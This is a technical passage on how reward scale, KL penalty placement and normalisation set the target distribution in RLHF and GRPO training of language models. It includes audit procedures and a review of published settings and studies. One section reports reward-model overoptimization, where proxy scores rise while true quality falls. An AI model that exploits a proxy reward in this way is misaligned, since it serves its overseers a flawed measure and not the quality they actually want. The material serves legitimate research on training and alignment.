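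An audit can follow the order of the code, starting with the raw reward. The auditor samples several outputs from the reference model for each of a few hundred prompts and computes the standard deviation of the reward within each prompt. Differences in average reward between prompts do not affect the target, but they increase the standard deviation computed over the whole pool. Suppose average rewards vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and rewards for a single prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. The pooled standard deviation is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so whitening at β = 0.05 gives a λ of 12 per within-prompt standard deviation, rather than 1/β = 20. Adding unusually easy or hard prompts to the training set would raise the pooled standard deviation and weaken the tilt on every prompt.

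The next step is normalisation, which may use fixed or running statistics. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed ones, scaling their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs from the reference model. In some runs they kept collecting human comparisons during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Normalisation kept a new version with more widely spread scores from changing the reward's balance with β.

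*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also uses fixed numbers, computed from ten outputs for each of 500 prompts. In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the reward they treated as ground truth by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. The new reward still ranks the outputs for every prompt perfectly, but λ is a thousand times smaller on the altered prompts than on the others. Pooled normalisation cannot fix this, because dividing all rewards by one number preserves that ratio.

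A running normaliser recomputes the reward's mean and standard deviation during training, so the target distribution changes as well. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the usual formula, which computes both from the current batch of the current model's outputs. If the standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 1 while β stays at 0.05, λ on the raw reward rises from 8 to 20. When the reward has a maximum, λ can keep rising, because a higher λ concentrates the outputs near the maximum, which lowers the standard deviation and raises λ again. No single λ describes such a run, so the training log should include the standard deviation used as the divisor.

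Weights, length penalties and clipping come next, and their order matters. If raw rewards have a standard deviation of 2.5, clipping at 5 after whitening leaves them unchanged up to 12.5 above the mean, while clipping at 5 before whitening caps them at 5.

The next step in the audit is to check how the code handles individual tokens. Usually, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward arrives at the end of the output, and each token carries its own penalty of β times the increase in its log probability. The penalty for the whole output should be the sum of these. Code that averages them over a 500-token output, while leaving the reward alone, effectively divides β by 500. Discounting can also change the balance between reward and penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a discount factor of 1, which means no discounting. At the first token of a 500-token output, a factor of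 0.99 would shrink the final reward to less than 1% of its value but leave that token's own penalty unchanged.

The last step to check is advantage normalisation. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an output, or a token, turned out than expected. Many programs whiten advantages across a batch before using them, which includes dividing them by their standard deviation. The effect on the target depends on where the KL penalty enters. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward, so the division rescales both terms equally and leaves λ unchanged. If the penalty is instead a separate term in the loss, the division rescales only the reward.

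The reference model needs checking too. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues divided the pretrained model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) by a temperature of 0.7 and used the result as the reference. This leaves λ unchanged but makes the prior sharper than the pretrained model's distribution.

Measuring the rescaling directly can catch steps that nobody documented. For two outputs to the same prompt, a researcher can set β to zero for a single update and record the number by which the program multiplies each output's log-probability gradient. The difference between these numbers, divided by the difference in raw reward, is the total factor on the reward. A second measurement, with β restored and the reward set to zero, gives the factor on the penalty.

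### Published settings

Published values of β vary widely and apply to rewards in different units. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) centres its reward model so that human-written summaries have an average reward of zero, which does not affect the target distribution. Its researchers chose β "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs.

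*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a more complicated pipeline with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The pipeline uses the safety score if the prompt carries a safety tag or if that score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then converts the chosen score from a probability back to log-odds and whitens it, partly to balance it against the KL penalty. Whitening divides scores from both reward models by the same standard deviation, so a retrained safety model with more spread-out scores would also weaken the tilt towards helpfulness.

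*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses PPO with a much larger initial β of 0.5 and a target divergence of 3.

| Recipe | Reward that β is weighed against | β | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, runs held at 8 nats | Variance 1 under the reference | Adjusted during training | About 4 per standard deviation, if rewards are normal |
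| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Centred reward model score | 0.02 | 50 per point |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Reward model score | 0.01–0.02 | 50–100 per point |
| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | Whitened log-odds | 0.01 | 100 per standard deviation |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B | Whitened log-odds | 0.005 | 200 per standard deviation |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | Normalised over a fixed pool | 0.05 | 20 per standard deviation |
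| *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* | Score passed to PPO | 0.5 at the start | 2 per unit at the start |

Comparing a λ per point with a λ per standard deviation requires knowing the standard deviation of the scores. If the book-summary scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, their λ would be 125 per standard deviation, higher than that of the smaller Llama 2 models even though the book-summary training used a larger β. If the standard deviation were 0.5, their λ would be only 25.

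The Llama 2 settings also define targets that no run could approach. For normally distributed rewards, a λ of 100 per standard deviation would raise the mean reward by 100 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of 5,000 nats from the reference model. No real reward model gives scores that high, so the exact target would concentrate on the highest-scoring texts. Meta's researchers trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The stopping point therefore probably affected the finished model at least as much as β did. The larger models also had twice the λ of the smaller ones, so comparing them mixes the effect of size with the effect of λ.

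Where recent recipes keep a KL penalty at all, it often sits inside GRPO, which needs a conversion of its own.

### How GRPO changes β

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G outputs and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean)/σ

where the mean and the standard deviation σ come from the rewards in that group. DeepSeek used this algorithm to train its reasoning model R1. The original version adds the KL penalty to the loss, after the division by σ. Multiplying every reward by 10 therefore has no effect, because σ grows tenfold as well.

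Dividing the reward by σ still changes its balance with the penalty. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, the division is like multiplying β by σ, so the effective coefficient is βσ. The penalty therefore weakens as the outcomes for a prompt become more uniform. For pass/fail rewards and large groups, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's current pass rate. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, had a default β of 0.04 when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. At that setting, the effective coefficient is 0.02 when half the outputs pass and 0.004 when either 99% or 1% pass.

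Those figures overstate the change for groups of a realistic size. When the pass rate p is 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failures. Their advantages are all zero, but the KL penalty still applies to them. For pass/fail rewards, the average over all groups has an exact formula. The reward part of the update raises the pass rate with strength E[σ]/(p(1 − p)), where E[σ] is the average group standard deviation, counting uniform groups as zero. Dividing β by this strength gives the effective coefficient, which the table lists for β = 0.04.

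| Pass rate | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 99% | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

In groups of G outputs, the effective coefficient cannot fall below β/√(G − 1). With eight outputs per prompt, the penalty on an easy prompt is therefore about 30% weaker than on a prompt of medium difficulty, rather than five times weaker. Raising the group size from 8 to 64 to get steadier estimates would more than halve the penalty on prompts with a 99% pass rate, even with β and the reward unchanged.

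### A stationary policy that ignores the size of the reward gap

Vojnovic and Yun also work out where GRPO would come to rest. They look for a stationary policy, one that the update leaves unchanged when the model generates its own training samples. They ignore clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model. For large groups, every output that the model still produces must satisfy

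π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the number of standard deviations by which the output's reward exceeds the model's average. The standard target has an exponential where this formula has a reciprocal, so GRPO's stationary policy is not an exponential tilt of the reference.

The reciprocal comes from the way GRPO programs compute the penalty. The penalty's average value equals the reverse KL, as intended, but its gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). (Vojnovic and Yun call this divergence the reverse KL, the opposite of the naming here.) Training follows the gradient, so the penalty has the effect of a forward KL penalty.

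The denominator must be positive, so every output the model still produces must score less than β standard deviations above the average. This is a strict limit at β = 0.04. With two possible answers, the better one scores √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average, where p is its probability. For that to be below 0.04, p must exceed 1/(1 + 0.04²), or 0.9984.

This calculation does not include the size of the reward gap. The table shows the probability of the better answer at β = 0.04 when the reference model assigns it a probability of 0.01.

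| Reward gap | Standard target | GRPO, pairs | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| 1 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.960 | 0.998 |

GRPO's stationary policy almost eliminates the lower-scoring answer even when the gap is 0.01 on the reward model's scale, which may be only error. At a gap of 1, GRPO suppresses the worse answer less than the standard target does, leaving it a probability of about 0.0016 in large groups, compared with roughly one in a billion. Randomness in the reward restores some sensitivity to the size of the gap. If the better answer wins only 55% of comparisons, its probability under GRPO with pairs falls from 0.96 to 0.61.

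Dividing by σ loses little useful information for pass/fail checks, since the gap is always 1, but it discards the calibration of a reward model's log-odds. Vojnovic and Yun show that two changes together essentially restore the standard target: subtracting the group mean without dividing by σ, and correcting the penalty so that its gradient is that of reverse KL. The reward is still multiplied by 1 − 1/G because each output contributes to its own group's mean, so λ is 0.875/β in groups of eight and 0.5/β in pairs.

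The analysis treats a whole output as a single choice. GRPO implementations usually apply the penalty token by token, so the formula is exact for one-token answers but only approximate for longer ones.

### The penalty in the loss or inside the reward

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with a true reverse-KL penalty and pass/fail rewards. Training proceeds in rounds, and in each round the model fully optimises its objective using the σ measured at the end of the previous round. Each optimum is then an ordinary exponential tilt with λ = 1/(βσ), and the pass rate follows

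log-odds(p_new) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/(β·√(p_old(1 − p_old) + ε))

where p_ref is the reference model's pass rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that any fixed point of this formula, where the new pass rate equals the old one, lies above the reference's pass rate.

The process does not always settle. With β = 5 and a reference pass rate of 0.001, almost every output fails at first, so σ is small and λ is large. The first round therefore raises the pass rate to 0.36. This makes σ large and λ small, so the second round lowers the pass rate to 0.0015. The third raises it to 0.15. Real training takes small steps and updates σ more often, which should dampen these swings, although Mroueh observed oscillation on some prompts.

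At the values of β that people use, the formula's only fixed point is a pass rate of almost 100%, where the target is the filtered model. A fixed point well below 100% exists only when β is above about 0.40 if the reference passes 1% of the time, or above about 1.5 if it passes half the time. The standard target with 0/1 rewards and β = 0.04 is almost the same as the filtered model, so the two objectives differ in practice mainly when β is large.

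Mroueh tested the theory on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GSM8K, a set of school math problems, at β = 0.1. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates moved closer to their predicted fixed points and then stopped improving, which Mroueh attributes to statistical and computational errors. Questions that the reference model never solved stayed mostly unsolved, as the formula predicts. The formula describes training prompts, and these questions were held out, so the test supports the general pattern better than the exact fixed points.

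*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives the same trade-off differently. For pass/fail rewards and large groups, dividing by σ makes the update follow the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the gradient of the pass rate p. The slope of the arcsine function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 1/σ. Maximising this function minus β times the reverse KL gives Mroueh's fixed-point condition without ε. Raising the pass rate from 98% to 100% increases the arcsine function about seven times as much as raising it from 50% to 52%.

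A program can instead subtract the penalty from each output's reward before normalising. It computes the adjusted reward r − β·log(π/π_ref), subtracts the group mean, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ̃. This scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so their relative weight is unchanged. For large groups, the average update for a prompt is 1/σ̃ times the gradient of the standard objective J. The target for each prompt therefore remains p_λ with λ = 1/β, and only the weight of each prompt relative to the others changes.

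But this divisor approaches zero as the policy approaches the target. At the exact target, the adjusted reward is β·log Z for every output, so σ̃ is zero. Close to the target, normalisation turns tiny differences in adjusted reward into advantages of ordinary size. Suppose all five outputs in a group are correct, their log-ratios log(π/π_ref) are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats, and β = 0.01. The adjusted rewards differ by at most 0.04, but the advantages run from +1.41 to −1.41, about as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones.

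*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* objects to this placement for a different reason. It takes the arcsine objective as the one to preserve, and proves that putting the penalty inside the reward distorts it. The proof is correct, but someone who wants the standard target would say that the arcsine is the distortion and that the shared divisor removes it. The paper's experiments are stronger evidence against the placement. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, all collapsed when trained on mathematics with the penalty inside the normalised reward. Either the arcsine argument or the vanishing divisor could explain the collapse, and the experiments do not show which. Training with a minimum value for σ̃ would be a simple test.

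The paper's alternative computes the advantage from the check alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the output. The usual penalty in the loss accounts only for each token's own drift, but an early token can lead to a context in which later tokens drift further. The corrected method did best on the largest model, where it solved 63.9% of AIME 2024 problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% for the usual penalty and 53.1% for no penalty. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better on the same test, by 46.5% to 41.1%. The corrected method still divides the reward by σ, so with β = 0.01 and the paper's groups of five, λ on the 0/1 reward is between about 170 and 200, depending on the pass rate, rather than 100.

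### Normalisation as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing by σ. It studies GRPO without a KL penalty, where dividing a prompt's gradient by σ only changes the size of its step. It proves, for a simplified model, that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. Long steps are less likely to overshoot where curvature is low, and dividing by σ gives longer steps to prompts whose rewards vary little. Under further assumptions, this speeds up convergence. In a real training run, estimated curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same checkpoint.

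Their experiments compare dividing by each prompt's σ, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing at all. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three seeds. The first three rows are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the last is for one with 7 billion.

| Test | Per-prompt σ | Batch-wide σ | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy problems | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
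| GSM8K, hard problems | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| MATH, training prompts (7B) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

The smaller model gained from per-prompt division, mostly in the middle of training, when some prompts were nearly solved and others were not. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were within the variation between seeds. The 7B model could already solve 68% of its training prompts at the start, so few remained to provide a signal, and those were similar in difficulty. In a separate 7B run on harder problems, per-prompt division finished about 2 points ahead of batch-wide division and 6 ahead of no division, but with only one seed. Groups of eight also limit the possible benefit, because among groups with mixed results the largest 1/σ is only 1.5 times the smallest.

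This defence does not apply when the KL penalty is in the loss. Dividing the reward by σ then changes both the step size and the target, and approaching a different target faster is not obviously an improvement. Dividing the penalty by the same σ, so that each prompt's coefficient is β/σ, separates the two effects. In large groups, this scales the whole gradient for a prompt by 1/σ and leaves λ at 1/β. Unlike σ̃, this σ comes from the raw rewards, so it does not vanish at the target unless every output scores the same. It still needs a minimum value for groups whose rewards are all equal.

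Batch-wide division is simpler because it applies one factor to every prompt, so an auditor can convert β with a single number from the log. In Ge and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, the smaller model scored 1 to 3 points lower with batch-wide division than with per-prompt division. The three-seed run on the larger model showed no measurable difference.

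## Checking whether training reaches the target

An audit of the code gives the inverse temperature of the target distribution, but training may stop well short of that target or settle somewhere else. Anyone who can compute an output's probability under both the trained model and the reference model can check. At the target, taking logarithms of the formula for p_λ gives

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

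The left side, the log-ratio, is how much the output's log-probability changed during training. For many outputs to one prompt, a plot of the log-ratio against reward should be a straight line with slope 1/β, which is λ. In the four-answer example with the reward doubled, the log-ratios are −1.88, 0.12, 0.12 and 2.12 for original rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the slope is 2 even though the settings file lists β = 1.

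At the target, the adjusted reward r − β·log(π/π_ref) is the same for every output to a given prompt. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, along with the converse that if the adjusted reward has zero variance and the trained model can produce everything the reference can, the model is at the target. When log-ratios are plotted against rewards, the scatter around the line therefore matters as much as its slope, because outputs with equal rewards must have equal log-ratios.

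If β = 0.05, the slope should be 20. If it is 6 instead, the two common explanations are that the run stopped early or that the software rescaled the reward, for example by dividing it by a standard deviation of 3.3. A slope that is still climbing across several checkpoints suggests early stopping. A slope that has levelled off is weaker evidence of rescaling, because this also happens when the learning rate decays to zero. Restarting briefly from the last checkpoint at a constant learning rate would show which explanation is right.

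The plot of the log-ratio against the reward may also be curved. If the program clipped the reward or passed it through a sigmoid, the log-ratio is linear only in the transformed reward. If it used GRPO with the penalty in the loss, π_ref/π, rather than its logarithm, is linear in the reward at the stationary policy.

### Measuring the slope

Each prompt has its own log Z, so the regression needs a separate intercept for each prompt. Without these intercepts, a model that has reached its target can appear to have missed it. For example, suppose a model is exactly at its target with λ = 20, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5 within prompts and 2 between them. If a prompt's average log-ratio is unrelated to its average reward, a single line fitted to all the points has a slope of only 20 × 1.5²/2.5², or 7.2.

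The log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens in the output. Averaging over 500 tokens instead would turn a slope of 20 into 0.04. Both models' probabilities should come from the same code at temperature 1, because training and generation software can differ in numerical precision. A consistent error of 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 500 tokens. The standard error of the slope falls as the number of outputs grows, and is about 0.5 with 400 outputs, a scatter of 5 nats around the line and a within-prompt reward spread of 0.5.

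The measured slope can depend on which outputs are sampled, unless the model has reached the target, where the relation holds for every output. Samples from the trained model leave out texts it has stopped producing, and samples from the reference model leave out rare texts that training made common. It is best to sample from both models and report the two slopes separately.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, measure how unequal the adjusted rewards are on samples from another model, π_other. They prove that the true shortfall of the trained model, π, is at most that measurement times the largest ratio π/π_other over all outputs. This ratio can be enormous for long outputs, so a low measurement on the reference model's samples alone does little to show that the shortfall is small.

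With a pass/fail reward, the failing outputs have to come from the reference, because a model at the target almost never fails. If the reference passes 30% of the time and β = 0.05, a model at the target fails about once in 200 million attempts. A model that passes 80% of the time has not reached the target, and the pass-rate formula gives its achieved λ as about 2.2.

### Measuring the distance in nats

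The slope shows how strongly the model favours reward, but not how far the model is from the target. The identity for J gives that distance, since the best possible J is β·log Z and the model falls short of it by β·KL(π‖p_λ). *GIST* (2026) states the same result for pass/fail checks. J is the average adjusted reward over the trained model's samples, so only log Z remains to be estimated. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that one can do this by averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference and taking the log of the average.

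This catches a failure that the constancy check can miss. In the toy case with five outputs, a model that always produces the first output has an adjusted reward of −1.303 every time, so the variance across its samples is zero. But β·log Z is 0.620, and the difference of 1.923 is the model's divergence from the target.

The estimate of Z has the same weakness as reweighting a pool of samples. If the samples don't include a few rare, high-scoring outputs, the estimate is too low and the model looks closer to the target than it is.

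The distance between the trained model and the intended target also splits into two parts. Among all distributions with the same expected reward as the model, the one with the least drift from the reference is p_λ for some λ. The first part is the model's divergence from this p_λ, which equals the model's drift beyond that minimum. The second part is the divergence between this p_λ and the intended target.

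Suppose a reference model passes 30% of the time, and a trained model passes 80% of the time after drifting 15 nats from it, with β = 0.05. Reaching 80% requires only 0.53 nats, so the other 14.5 nats went into changes that didn't raise the pass rate. The trained model is 17.8 nats from the target, which is the sum of those 14.5 nats and another 3.3 that come from too small a λ. Training for longer might remove the 3.3 nats, but not necessarily the 14.5.

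All of these figures use reverse KL. Measuring forward KL requires samples from the target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses upper and lower bounds on log Z, whose difference limits the sum of the forward and reverse KL between a sampler and its target. The lower bound is J/β. The upper bound is the average of log π_ref + r/β − log π over samples from the target. With a pass/fail check and a small β, reference outputs that pass are close to such samples, so the test takes little compute for prompts that the reference solves reasonably often.

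### When the network cannot represent the target

Extra drift can arise when no setting of the network's weights reproduces the target. Dymetman built an example small enough to solve without sampling. Every output consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. An output passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine outputs. In the reference model, each token depends on all earlier tokens. The model's next-token probabilities come from random scores and are only mildly uneven, and about 35% of its outputs pass.

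The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before. It generates the last token without access to the first, so it cannot represent the filtered model (the reference restricted to passing outputs). Dymetman maximised J over such models for a range of λ, using exact gradients and 8,000 steps.

| λ | Entropy (nats or bits as reported) | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
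| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The entropies are in nats, so 27 equally likely sequences would have an entropy of 3.3. The entropy is about 3.1 near the reference and about 2.0 for the filtered model. As λ rises, the pass rate approaches 100%, but the model keeps fewer of the nine passing sequences. Six of them, which together have about 49% of the filtered model's probability, almost disappear.

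Dymetman measured closeness to the filtered model by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. At large λ the distance ends near 0.67, compared with 0.37 for the best bigram model Dymetman found. The forward KL from the filtered model rises to about 6.3 nats, compared with about 1.0 for the bigram model that minimises it. However, the KL-minimising model passes only 39% of the time, so its closeness involves a large loss of correctness. Eight random reference models showed the same pattern, with an average total variation distance of 0.70 at λ = 50.

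Total variation distance improves at first, for λ between about 2 and 5, because probability moves from failing to passing outputs. The forward KL worsens throughout because it is very sensitive to any passing output becoming rare. To check whether correct outputs are becoming rare in a real run, one can track the log-probability the model assigns to a fixed set of correct reference outputs.

### Why a small gain in pass rate wins

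For two models π and π′ with pass rates μ and μ′, Dymetman's comparison is

KL(π‖p_λ) − KL(π′‖p_λ) = [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π′‖π_ref)] − λ·(μ − μ′)

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, while the last term grows in proportion to λ. So any advantage in pass rate outweighs any finite difference in drift once λ is large enough.

Dymetman compares two candidates in the five-output toy case. The first nearly matches the filtered model, at a distance of 0.07, and passes 93% of the time. The second is at a distance of 0.54, gives 88% of its probability to a single output, and passes 98% of the time. Their drifts from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, respectively. The second has the higher J once λ exceeds 0.78/0.05, or about 16, which includes β = 0.05 (λ = 20). The exact target has a higher J than either, so the comparison matters only when training cannot reach the target.

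A next-token model can easily memorise one correct output, but to match the filtered model it must assign the right probabilities at every branch. Dymetman infers that a small β pushes a restricted model towards a few memorised answers, but calls this a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

The model class explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model can spread its probability over 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions and still pass every time. Such a model has the same pass rate as one that always produces 000, but less drift, so its J is higher at every β. The rest of the collapse, from three sequences to one, therefore looks like a failure of gradient ascent.

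Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. The trained model could use all the previous tokens, and so could represent the target, but it still collapsed at large λ when training started from the reference. The steep early gain in pass rate drew it towards a single output before it got near the target. Starting from a solution at moderate λ reduced the collapse substantially. A team that wants a small β might therefore do better to lower it gradually, although a 27-sequence example is weak evidence for large models. Transformers read the whole text so far, so they don't have the bigram model's limitation. But Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checks still produce filtered models that no standard next-token model can match.

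### Stopping early

Stopping early is sometimes equivalent to using a larger β. Zhang and Zhang show that T exact rounds of training at β, each using the previous round's result as its reference, have the same target as a single round at β/T. A run that stops after three of ten such rounds therefore has λ = 3/β relative to the original model and lies exactly on the path of targets.

Refreshing the reference also implicitly rescales the reward. With β = 0.05 and five exact rounds, the slope is 20 against the latest reference but 100 against the original. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments, refreshing the reference raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 32.96 to 46.58. Part of that gain may come from a weaker penalty.

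Ordinary gradient steps don't follow the path of targets. If each output has its own adjustable score, a policy-gradient step changes that score in proportion to the output's current probability. Two passing outputs with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.10 should keep their ratio of 2.2 to 1, but the more likely one's score rises more at every step, so the ratio grows. A run that stops early can therefore have both too small a λ and the wrong proportions among passing outputs.

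In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3 models with PPO against small reward models and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. As training continued, the larger reward model's score rose and then fell. Varying the KL penalty did not change this score at a given amount of drift from the initial model. The penalty only made the score level off sooner, so they compared it to early stopping. They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

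The penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given drift. In theory, this is expected if the penalty moved the runs closer to the path of targets, which have the highest reward for their drift. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO drifted much further in KL than best-of-N sampling for the same optimisation, so the PPO models were well off that path.

Later work shows that the decline with further optimisation also occurs with methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes models trained directly on preference pairs, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and tilted the policy, and the amount of preference data limited the gain under both. Better optimisation therefore still requires choosing a stopping point or a suitable β, because the target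 itself can be too far from the reference model for the reward model to score outputs accurately.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found something similar with a reward that checks answers rather than an imperfect model of human preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its score on held-out competition problems began to fall, then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference. Small penalties, with β of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, only delayed the decline, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At β = 1 the model stayed stable but stopped improving.

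### Penalties with the wrong gradient

A run can also miss its target because the penalty in the code differs from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples. For each token, K1 is log(π/π_ref), and K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which usually varies less. Both estimates are correct on average, but as with GRPO's penalty, that does not guarantee a correct gradient.

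Changing the weights affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each sampled output and which outputs the model samples. If the estimator is in the loss, automatic differentiation includes only the change in the estimate. If the estimator is subtracted from the reward, the update includes only the change in sampling. For K1, the change in the estimate averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the full gradient.

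| Estimator and position | Average gradient of the penalty | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, β has no effect on average and only adds noise. With K3 in the reward, the minus sign pushes the model away from tokens the reference would produce, which probably contributes to the collapse. K3 in the loss is the usual choice in GRPO. In every case, the logged KL can be accurate while the model trains on a different penalty, so the mistake won't show up in the log.

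Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems without dividing rewards by a standard deviation. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss gave Qwen relative gains of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. These results favour K1 in the reward, the unbiased version, but they don't show that it came closer to p_λ. The same β gives penalties of different strength in the two versions, and models generally scored better with smaller β. On a code-reasoning task, a third model did best with no penalty.

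Putting K1 in the reward is still the right default for someone who wants the standard target. In the VeRL training library, this means setting `use_kl_in_reward` to true and `kl_penalty` to "kl". Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives an unbiased gradient.

These results assume that the current model generates its own training samples. Large systems often train on outputs from an older version, and Tang and colleagues show in a small exact example that the usual penalised update then fails to converge to the target. Suppose there are two possible outputs with rewards 0 and 1, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. The target then gives the better output a probability of 73%. If every sample comes from the reference and the update doesn't correct for this, the effect of the reward stays constant while the effect of the penalty shrinks as the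 model becomes more certain. The penalty is never large enough to offset the reward, so the better output's probability climbs towards 100%.

### A stronger penalty and forward KL

Huang and colleagues measured both divergences after 100 steps of continued training. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. They attribute this to reverse KL being mode-seeking, meaning it penalizes a model very little for dropping text that the reference would produce.

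The exact targets behave differently. For a pass/fail reward and a reference that passes 30% of the time, they are:

| β | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Here, as with GRPO's stationary policy, a larger β shrinks the forward KL faster than the reverse KL. Huang and colleagues' runs showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that their models had not reached either optimum. That is plausible after only 100 steps. Their finding is good evidence that raising β doesn't reliably preserve the reference model's abilities within a realistic amount of training, but it is weaker evidence about the target that β defines.

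Forward KL from the reference is also an imperfect warning sign, because it rises when the model drops wrong answers as well as when it drops right ones. Measuring it from the filtered model instead leaves out the wrong answers.

### Reward scale without a penalty

With β = 0, there is no p_λ to reach, and multiplying the reward leaves the set of optimal distributions unchanged. Where the model ends up within that set depends on its starting point, the optimiser and when training stops. One can still measure the slope of the log-ratio against reward to describe how strongly the finished model favours reward, but the settings don't predict a value to compare it with.

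Without a KL penalty, rescaling the reward mainly changes the size of the gradient. With plain gradient ascent, doubling the reward is the same as doubling the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. Gao and colleagues relied on this cancellation when they rescaled their reward models after the experiments. They expected no effect on the reinforcement learning runs, nearly all of which had no KL penalty.

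Adam doesn't always cancel a change in reward scale. If the program clips large gradients before passing them to Adam, scaling up the reward makes clipping more frequent. If the scale changes during training, Adam's running measure of gradient size takes time to adjust. A scaling factor that varies between prompts doesn't cancel either, because it changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

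Adam doesn't undo the effect of rescaling rewards in a run with a KL penalty. It rescales the combined gradient of reward and penalty, which cancels a factor common to both but doesn't change their ratio.

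## Judging what happens to pretrained knowledge

Pretraining gives a language model facts, languages and skills that may be unrelated to a later reward. Researchers call the loss of such abilities during further training catastrophic forgetting. The target formula shows exactly what a larger reward scale puts at risk on the training prompts, but most tests of forgetting use other prompts, where the formula gives no guarantee.

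### What the target keeps

Outputs with equal rewards have the same relative probabilities under the target distribution as under the reference model, however the rewards are scaled. Suppose a grader checks only that an answer about a capital city is one sentence long. Among one-sentence answers, the proportion that name the right city is the same under the target as under the reference model, whether λ is 1 or 1,000.

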